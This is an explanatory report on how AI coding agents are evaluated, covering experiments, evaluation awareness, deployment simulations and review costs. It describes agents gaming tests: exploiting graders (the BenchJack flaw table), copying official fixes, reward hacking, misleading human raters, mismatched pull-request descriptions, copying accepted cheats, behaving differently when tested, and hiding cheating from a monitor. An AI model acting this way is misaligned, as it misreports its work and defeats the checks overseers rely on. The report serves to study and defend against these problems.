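METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both intervals include zero: they run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one. METR regards these results as an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping, mainly because of who and what was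 missing:

- More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.
- Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.
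- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of those.

To see how much the second problem could matter, suppose AI saves 10% of the time on four-fifths of a developer's work and 60% on the rest. If the developer submits only the four-fifths, the experiment will find a 10% saving, although AI saves 20% across all the work. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers, but has only very weak evidence about how far off they are.

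Here, people's choices excluded the tasks on which AI would have helped most, whereas in the GitHub studies they excluded the agents' failures. So we can't safely assume that live data always make AI look better than it is.

Some developers also did different kinds of work when they had agents, or said the quality of their work on a task depended on whether they could use AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken.

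METR is considering several redesigns. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to join, and the study would need more people to detect the same effect. METR could also give everyone a fixed set of tasks, which would stop developers from choosing which tasks to include but lose the advantage of using their own work.

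A company comparing two agents should have less trouble than METR, because most people care more about having an agent at all than about which one they get. The company can also hide the agents' names.

### Do agents behave in tests as they do in use?

Even a perfectly representative set of tasks could mislead if agents work differently during tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can bias results either way, because a model may behave well when it is being tested, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

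Models often recognize when they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on models' internal activity could tell test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance for all six models studied. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) includes cases in which a model worked out which benchmark it was taking.

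OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measures the difference between tests and ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched its reasoning for "metagaming", or thoughts about how someone would oversee or judge the work.

| Source of the records | GPT-5.2 called it a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
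| --- | --- | --- |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench, a private coding benchmark | 99.51% | 16.91% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |

The first column measures what the model can recognise when asked, not what it thinks about while working. The model often relied on obvious clues, such as a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. The comparison is also unfair to the coding benchmarks, because the real conversations came from ChatGPT and excluded work in Codex. Real coding jobs might look more like tests than ordinary chats do.

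The UK AI Security Institute used a design that could separate these explanations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the institute's researchers summarised tasks that staff had given to Claude Code and ran them again in a test environment. Because the tasks are real, a model that recognises the test must have done so from the environment.

### Does recognising a test change the work?

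Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the agent does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six made the right decision less often in the tests, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they know they are being tested.

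Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that it was a test made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose moved success rates substantially in one direction, and naming a wrong purpose moved them in the other. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong. For example, an agent that thinks a safety test is measuring persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

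In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave newer models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. These results seem to disagree with Hsu and Arnesen's, but they could fit because the line also said that the benchmark measured "agent behaviour", which revealed what the test was for. The experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used one environment, so it is weak evidence about how Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere.

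Developers often publish how frequently a model notices a test, but not what difference noticing makes. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the figures don't show whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made.

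A drop in how often a model mentions being tested can be ambiguous too. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that this wasn't clearly an improvement. A model may notice tests just as often but mention them less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar warning, although Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of the report's safety tests as in ordinary use.

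Nearly all of this research is about safety and honesty, so it doesn't show whether an agent that recognises SWE-bench writes better or worse code than it would for a real maintainer. There is little reason to expect a model to fix bugs less well in real use, but it may write less readable code if the task looks like one that only a program will check.

### Tests built from real use

Developers can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real requests. In a production evaluation, the material comes from what users have already asked a deployed model to do. Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation:

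1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
3. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Use a model judge to count how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

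The real users never see the new replies, so a bad one harms nobody. But they also can't accept or reject them, so the method measures misbehaviour better than the usefulness of the work. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of simulated conversations of this kind as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones.

The researchers applied the method to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in 13 cases where the prompts covered a misbehaviour and its real rate changed by at least half between models. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did in seven.

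Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than a no-change guess in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average error, by the researchers' chosen measure, was no lower. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

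OpenAI has since used the method on newer models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of the problems listed in the GPT-5.6 system card came from such simulations. According to the card, GPT-5.6 Sol was too persistent in pursuing a user's goal more often than its predecessor was.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their work depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original request. Letting an unreleased agent use the live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some online services. With these resources, a model asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated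 one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. Without them, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

The sample in the ChatGPT experiments left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million. Old conversations also can't include the new tasks people will try once a better model comes out.

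Outsiders rarely have access to such records. As a substitute, the researchers tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The researchers haven't tested whether a public collection would work for agents.

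## How each test is gamed

A test with the right tasks can still mislead if someone works on the score instead of the tasks. A developer can train a model for a particular test, or run many tests and publish only the best results. The agent can also get a high score on its own by satisfying the scoring rule without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking.

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recounts an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica in which a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. The new version passed its tests but had stopped storing data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the agent had the database calculate the answer to each request. A real customer would have noticed the problem almost at once.

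### Training on a benchmark's answers

SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, so a developer who trains on public code can unintentionally train on the answers. OpenAI found the Gemini 3 Flash response containing the username fix during a wider search. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the issue, the official fix and the hidden tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to try to get details of the task from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One model judge rated how much they revealed. When they revealed a lot, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't told them too much.

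All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix to Django's login code when given a fragment of the issue's title. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.

A model that can reproduce a fix from memory may still solve the task without using that memory. But GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require an option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added an option with that name around version 4.1.

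Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Some of the 31 successes may have been good guesses, and OpenAI published examples of contamination rather than a count, so nobody knows how many points came from memory. OpenAI ran the same search on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

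### Training on approval

Testing an agent on unfixed issues keeps developers from training it on the fixes, but they can still train it on what people approve of. The agent may then learn to win approval without doing better work.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then train the first model to score well on the predictions. One of the models tested answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs.

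The researchers then paid people to judge work from before and after the training, with a bonus for judging correctly. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they could run the programs.

| | Answers, general ratings | Answers, ratings for this task | Programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
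| Wrong work approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the second column, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence. The programming model's faulty code now passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote, was harder to read, and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

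In the formula for approval rates, this training raised *f*, the share of bad work that reviewers approve, and left *q*, the share of work that is good, almost unchanged. *f* also rises when reviewers become habituated and check less carefully, but here the reviewers were no less careful and the errors were harder to see.

The experiment is old, and the evaluators had little time. The programming result also depends partly on a substitute for human ratings. Wen and colleagues had too few ratings, so they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot had mostly relied on a couple of simple tests. The result is therefore evidence about training on weak tests as well as training on approval.

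Developers now train on live approval at a much larger scale. Reviewers' decisions are usually scarce, but a product with enough users produces them constantly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the code editor company Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions to the model's work. Cursor can release a new version of the model every five hours.

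Cursor's model, Composer, learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so the model began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer and fewer edits.

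Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas a user who needs working code will complain. This argument is persuasive for failures that users can see, such as an agent that keeps asking questions, but less so for hidden bugs. In a randomised comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the trained model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages, but a user who hasn't noticed a bug also keeps the edit and doesn't complain.

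### Reporting only the successes

A developer can also game the test without changing the model, by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance at a conference. If reviewers judge each paper independently, ten such submissions have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one acceptance. A developer who submits ten papers and announces only those accepted tells readers almost nothing about the system. Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents can write extra papers cheaply.

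Repeated attempts help much less on a large benchmark, because each score is an average over hundreds of tasks. If an agent's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs will be only about 2.3 points above its average. A developer can gain more by choosing which benchmark to report, since two benchmarks can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

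### What the AI Scientist's developers disclosed

Sakana's AI Scientist is a useful case because its developers said how many papers they had submitted. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that they sent three to a workshop at ICLR 2025 and that one scored high enough for acceptance. They had agreed with the organisers beforehand to withdraw any that passed review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) adds that they tried no other venue and that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

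At that rate, three papers of ordinary quality would get at least one acceptance 97% of the time and no more than one about 22% of the time. The result is therefore also compatible with papers as good as the workshop's average.

The researchers selected twice before the three papers reached reviewers. They picked three of the roughly 40 ideas the system generated, then ran the system several times on each idea and submitted the best manuscript for each. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for review. They say they wanted to know whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would.

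That disclosure shows that one in three isn't the system's success rate. Nobody could have worked this out from the paper if the developers had announced only the acceptance. The developers also checked the accepted paper's code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between training and testing, a fault that neither of the two published reviews mentions.

### Easy tasks and friendly reviewers

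Someone running a live test can raise the approval rate without hiding anything, by choosing which tasks to attempt and which projects to submit to. Projects merge documentation changes more often than performance fixes, and a project that has merged most of its earlier pull requests from agents is likely to merge the next one.

An AI tool can also raise its acceptance rate by attempting less. Cursor reports that a new version of Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types, makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of typing, users accept about as many suggestions as before. Fewer interruptions do benefit users, and Cursor reported both figures, but someone who saw only the acceptance rate would think the tool had become much more capable.

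### Descriptions that don't match the code

Reviewers often begin with a pull request's description, which the agent has usually written. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 agent pull requests. They used a formula that checks, for example, whether a pull request changes any test files when its description mentions tests. It flagged 406 pull requests (1.7%) as clear mismatches. In a set of mismatches that people classified, 45.4% of the descriptions claimed changes the agent hadn't made and 22.0% left out significant changes it had made.

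Reviewers accepted most of the pull requests whose descriptions didn't match the code, except when the agent was GitHub Copilot. For the other four agents, projects accepted 62% of these flagged pull requests and about 82% of the rest. Including Copilot lowers the rates to 28.3% and 80.0%, but this doesn't show that reviewers usually catch the problem. Copilot submitted 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and projects merged only 3.4% of those. Many were probably unfinished, since the researchers advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and "work in progress" labels.

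The formula also doesn't check whether code does what its description says, so it would miss undisclosed changes in behaviour like those Qi and colleagues found in merged performance fixes. If developers train agents on merges, a wrong description that helps a patch get merged earns the same reward as an accurate one. None of this is evidence that agents intend to mislead anyone.

### Full marks without doing any tasks

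Automatic graders can be much easier to fool than reviewers. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley built an agent to exploit eight well-known agent benchmarks. Without solving a single task, the agent scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

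The following month, the same researchers published a tool that automates such attacks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, call it BenchJack. It directs a coding agent through three stages:

1. Study how the benchmark runs, and find the points where the grader handles anything the agent controls.
2. Search for known kinds of flaw.
3. Build an exploit, run it through the benchmark's official procedure, and keep improving it.

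The exploit may use only information and actions that a model would have during an ordinary test. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, which the researchers group into eight classes:

| Flaw | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The agent and the grader share an environment | The agent changes something the grader relies on |
| The answers come with the test | The agent copies them |
| The grader runs material from the agent | That material interferes with the grading |
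| A model judge reads unfiltered work | The work contains instructions to the judge |
| The grader matches text loosely | The right keywords earn full marks |
| The scoring logic has gaps | The agent meets an easier condition than the real one |
| The grader trusts output the agent can influence | A false report of success counts as success |
| The agent has unnecessary permissions | It reaches files or websites it doesn't need |

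BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, again without solving any tasks. It scored below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so one serious design error was usually enough to game the whole benchmark. The most common serious errors were sharing an environment and trusting output that the agent could influence.

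Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The original exploits rarely worked after that, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked the repaired versions. The repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. The researchers blame basic design choices that a patch can't undo, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

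Repeated repairs worked on the four better-designed benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro). After three rounds, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks in each, and none in WebArena or OSWorld. A more capable attacker might still find flaws that BenchJack missed.

### How often agents really cheat

BenchJack is designed to cheat, while ordinary agents are instructed to do the task. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts by ordinary agents on five benchmarks. They work at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro. Model judges read the log of each attempt. An attempt counted as cheating only if its log contained evidence that the agent knowingly chose a specific shortcut and that the shortcut affected, or was meant to affect, the grade.

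The table gives the share of passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks on which at least one passing attempt had cheated:

| Developer | Earlier model | Next model compared | Latest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Much of this cheating involved finding the official fix in the project's version history, which the benchmark had left accessible. The cheating casts doubt on the apparent progress on the benchmark's public tasks, where OpenAI reports that the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Still, GPT-6 Astra passed only eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol in this comparison, with no detected cheating. A model that copies an answer, or its successor, may be able to do the task honestly.

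Luo and colleagues don't attribute the recent fall in cheating to better alignment, because the agents didn't all run under the same conditions and the newest ones may have had less access to the answers. If a model stops cheating on a task and then fails it, that task also drops out of the calculation. This explains little of Anthropic's improvement, however, because Fable 5 had cheated on 24 of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

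Two of the researchers checked the judges on a small sample of 39 attempts, which they labelled by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the judges gave the same verdict as they did on all 31.

Some of these shortcuts would be sensible in real work. If a later version of a library already contains a fix, a good engineer will usually look it up rather than write a new one. On a benchmark, looking it up defeats the purpose, because the developer wants to know whether the agent can work out a fix by itself.

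### Models that side with their grader

An agent that cheats on one benchmark may have learned a particular trick, or it may have learned to do whatever it predicts its grader will reward. The second would affect every kind of test, but it is hard to detect because a model that optimizes for its score behaves the same way as one that optimizes for doing the job when the grader rewards good work.

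In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents that reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

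| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents therefore moved the early version's behaviour by 16 points and the late version's by 78. The researchers found the same trend, though less consistently, when the choice was only about coding style. Across 14 coding tests, later versions more often followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 points to 86.

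o3 is an old model now, and these were unreleased versions, so the percentages don't describe what people use today. The mechanism is more important here than the figures. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a deployed model as a grader too, and a human reviewer could play the same part. A model that aimed at a reviewer's approval would do good work whenever the reviewer could tell the difference, so its approval rate would look fine.

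### Cheating spreads after a cheat is accepted

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's results, so one successful cheat can affect more than one score. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

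When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code and see whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

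Agents seem to have treated acceptance of their code as permission to cheat. When told in one sentence that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated without any example to copy, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this. But agents also learn how to cheat from examples, which may be why rejecting a cheat didn't stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record then cheated too.

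Correcting the record later only partly reduced copying. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate cut cheating to 20% when the cheat was unlabeled, but 82% of agents still cheated when the record listed it as accepted by the system.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record for one problem were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation. When the second problem had an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared.

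Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task contained a faulty test, so these rates don't measure how often cheating starts in ordinary work. In most experiments, a program decided what to accept. Agents in real projects also learn from code that people have already merged, and a bad merge might have a similar effect, but the experiments didn't test that.

### Comparing the defences

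No single defence covers all of these problems:

| Defence | What it prevents or catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden or renewed tasks | Answers recalled from training | Attacks on the grader |
| Isolated grader | Tampering with scores, copying stored answers | Work that exploits weak tests |
| Attempts registered in advance | Failures the developer doesn't report | Anything the agent does |
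| Random assignment | Easy tasks and friendly reviewers | Faulty work that looks good |
| Delayed audit | Faults that come to light later | Faults that never do |

Live tests have an advantage in the first row because every new issue is a new task. Benchmark designers have to keep writing new tasks or guard the ones they have. OpenAI recommends putting published tasks behind a password. It also recommends adding canary strings, unique pieces of text that help developers find a benchmark in their training data and remove it, though these work only if developers do the filtering.

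Isolating a grader is difficult. Luo and colleagues describe a repair to one SWE-Bench Pro task that removed the answer from the version history. The recorded cheat failed when they replayed it, but a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new attempts read it. They recommend running fresh agents after every repair and checking that an agent that doesn't cheat can still pass.

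Isolation can also change how hard a task is. In another case, three models had completed a robotics task by downloading an existing description of the robot. After the researchers cut off internet access, the models passed only one of nine new attempts, though they passed that one without cheating.

Registration is the only defence in the table that addresses unreported failures, and it has to begin early. The AI Scientist's developers disclosed their three submissions, but a full register would also have included every manuscript they generated and set aside. A developer can still practise in private before registering. An outside tester could avoid this problem by choosing the tasks and running the agent.

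Live tests should randomly assign reviewers as well as tasks. If an agent's users choose who reviews its patches, they can still pick the most lenient person on the project.

A delayed audit should use a different method from the original review. An auditor who reads the same persuasive description may make the same mistake, whereas running the software might expose it. Vaid's results also suggest that when an audit finds a cheat, hiding it from other agents is safer than marking it as rejected.

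### Which kinds are easier to detect, and which get worse with training

Cheating on an automatic grader is probably the easiest kind to detect, because the agent usually has to open a file, visit a website or write suspicious code, and the logs record it. Contamination is harder to detect. A model that recites a fix has almost certainly seen it, but a model may also remember enough to help without being able to recite it. Readers can't detect undisclosed failures from an accepted paper alone. Persuasive but faulty work is also hard to detect, because the reviewer, who is best placed to report the fault, has missed it.

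Training on results can make an agent's gaming worse, because the agent becomes more likely to repeat any shortcut that earns a reward. This can happen quickly with automatic graders, since an agent can make thousands of attempts in a short time. But the developer can also find the shortcut in the logs, close it and train again. The low cheating rates for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that training doesn't inevitably increase cheating, although less access to the answers may explain part of the fall.

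Training on human approval is more worrying when reviewers can't see the errors. Wen and colleagues found the problem only because they had answers and tests more reliable than their evaluators. A company that trains on merges or the edits users keep may have no such check, and its approval rate will rise whether the work improves or only looks better.

Adding a better detector to the reward can backfire too. Vaid cites an earlier experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor found cheating in its written reasoning. Under heavy training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention to cheat. Developers therefore need to keep some checks out of training, including some of the hidden tests and delayed audits they use to judge the finished agent.

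## What each test costs and who pays

Hidden tests, delayed audits and independent reviewers make a test harder to game, but someone has to pay for them. The cost of testing an agent has five parts, which fall differently on benchmarks and live tests:

| Cost | Benchmark | Live approval test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building tasks | High, mostly before the first run | Low, because the work already exists |
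| Running the agent | Often a few dollars per task | Similar for small jobs, much more for long ones |
| Judging results | Almost nothing with an automatic grader | Reviewer time for every result |
| Waiting for decisions | Hours | Days or months |
| Harm from mistakes | Small if the agent is sealed off | Can fall on users, reviewers and strangers |

Building a benchmark carefully is expensive. Each of FrontierCode's 150 tasks took more than 40 hours of work, which at $100 an hour comes to more than $4,000 per task, or $600,000 in total. SWE-bench avoided most of that cost by reusing old pull requests, but other people later spent a lot of time finding its faults. Designers also have to keep replacing benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and several other popular benchmarks had successors within two years.

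Running costs vary most for long tasks. The experiments that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, and cost had no clear relationship to difficulty. Nearly all of the $1,000 cost of their own App Store run came from waiting. The shadow evaluations had a budget of $3,000 in model credits per paper.

### A budget for comparing two agents

The table assumes that a reviewer costs $100 an hour and spends an hour on each result, and that one attempt costs $3.26 in model fees, as in Ndzomga's figures for SWE-bench Verified. It uses the sample-size formula from the case for benchmarks, with 80% power. When both agents attempt the same tasks, it assumes a variance of 0.24 for the difference between their results.

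| True success rates | Live work, separate tasks | Same old tasks, human reviewers | Same old tasks, automatic grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% and 65% | 2,940 reviews, $294,000 | 1,500 reviews, $150,000 | $4,900 in model fees |
| 60% and 70% | 706 reviews, $70,600 | 376 reviews, $37,600 | $1,200 |
| 60% and 80% | 158 reviews, $15,800 | 94 reviews, $9,400 | $300 |

Model fees would add only about 3% to the two columns with human reviewers. The last column leaves out the cost of building the benchmark. The top row needs 750 tasks, which would cost $3 million to build at FrontierCode's $4,000 per task, about as much as ten live comparisons. If building a task only means spending an hour checking an old pull request and its tests, 750 tasks would cost $75,000, and the benchmark would be cheaper than one live comparison.

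This budget depends most on the assumption that each review takes an hour. Experts on GDPval spent 109 minutes on their first comparison for a task, while the owner of wavesurfer.js merged a fix within four minutes. At ten minutes per result, the largest live test would cost $49,000 instead of $294,000. But if hurried reviewers are only half as good at telling good work from bad, the difference between the two agents' approval rates also halves. The test then needs about four times as many results, which raises the cost to $196,000.

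Reviewers also have other work. If 20 people each gave the test five hours a week, 2,940 reviews would take 29 weeks. Developers would probably have replaced both agents by then.

### When useful work pays for its own review

These figures treat every review as a pure cost, which is unfair to live tests. If a company needed the task done anyway, an approved result saves a person from doing it, and a colleague from reviewing that person's work. The average saving per result is then:

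saving = *a* × (*D* + *R*) − *R*

Here *a* is the approval rate, *D* is the cost of having a person do the task, and *R* is the cost of one review. If *D* is $200 and *R* is $100, the agent's work must be approved more than a third of the time to cover the cost of reviewing it. Two agents with approval rates of 60% and 65% would save an average of $87.50 per result. The $294,000 test would leave the company about $257,000 better off, provided it has 2,940 suitable tasks it wants done. If the approval rate were 23%, the raw rate at which METR's maintainers accepted agents' patches, the company would lose $31 per result, or about $91,000 in total.

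Approving bad work can wipe out the saving. In the earlier example where half of the work is good, reviewers approve 45% of the results, which saves $35 per result by this formula. But one result in ten is bad work that reviewers approved. If each of those mistakes costs $500 to find and repair, that adds an average of $50 per result, and the company loses $15 per result.

The argument depends on somebody wanting the task done. Even a correct patch saves no one any time if nobody asked for it. Whoever provides the time for review also has to be the one who benefits. This is true when a company tests an agent on its own backlog, but not when a developer sends an agent's patches to volunteers, because the developer gets the data and the volunteers do the reviewing.

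### Review at a firm that doubled its output

A company that can afford reviews may still not have enough reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and by the end of the study period it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

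| | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

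He and colleagues also compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same person in the same month, adjusting for size. After the goal was announced, the AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge or rejection. They received about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The review times include hours when nobody was looking at the code, so they can't replace the one-hour assumption in the budget.

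Pull requests that people commented on during review never got back to their old speed. Before the increase, nine in ten of them were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by letting more work skip human review.

Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request. At $100 an hour, $19 would pay for less than 12 minutes of a reviewer's time, so a careful human review can cost more than the model, even at a company where AI writes most of the code.

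The reduced review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, but He and colleagues caution that this measure misses outages and code that is hard to maintain. They studied one company, which had unusually favourable conditions and wasn't running an experiment on its agents. But a live test large enough to strain a firm's reviewers would also lead to less review, and its approval rate could rise because people had stopped reading closely.

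### How much review is worth paying for

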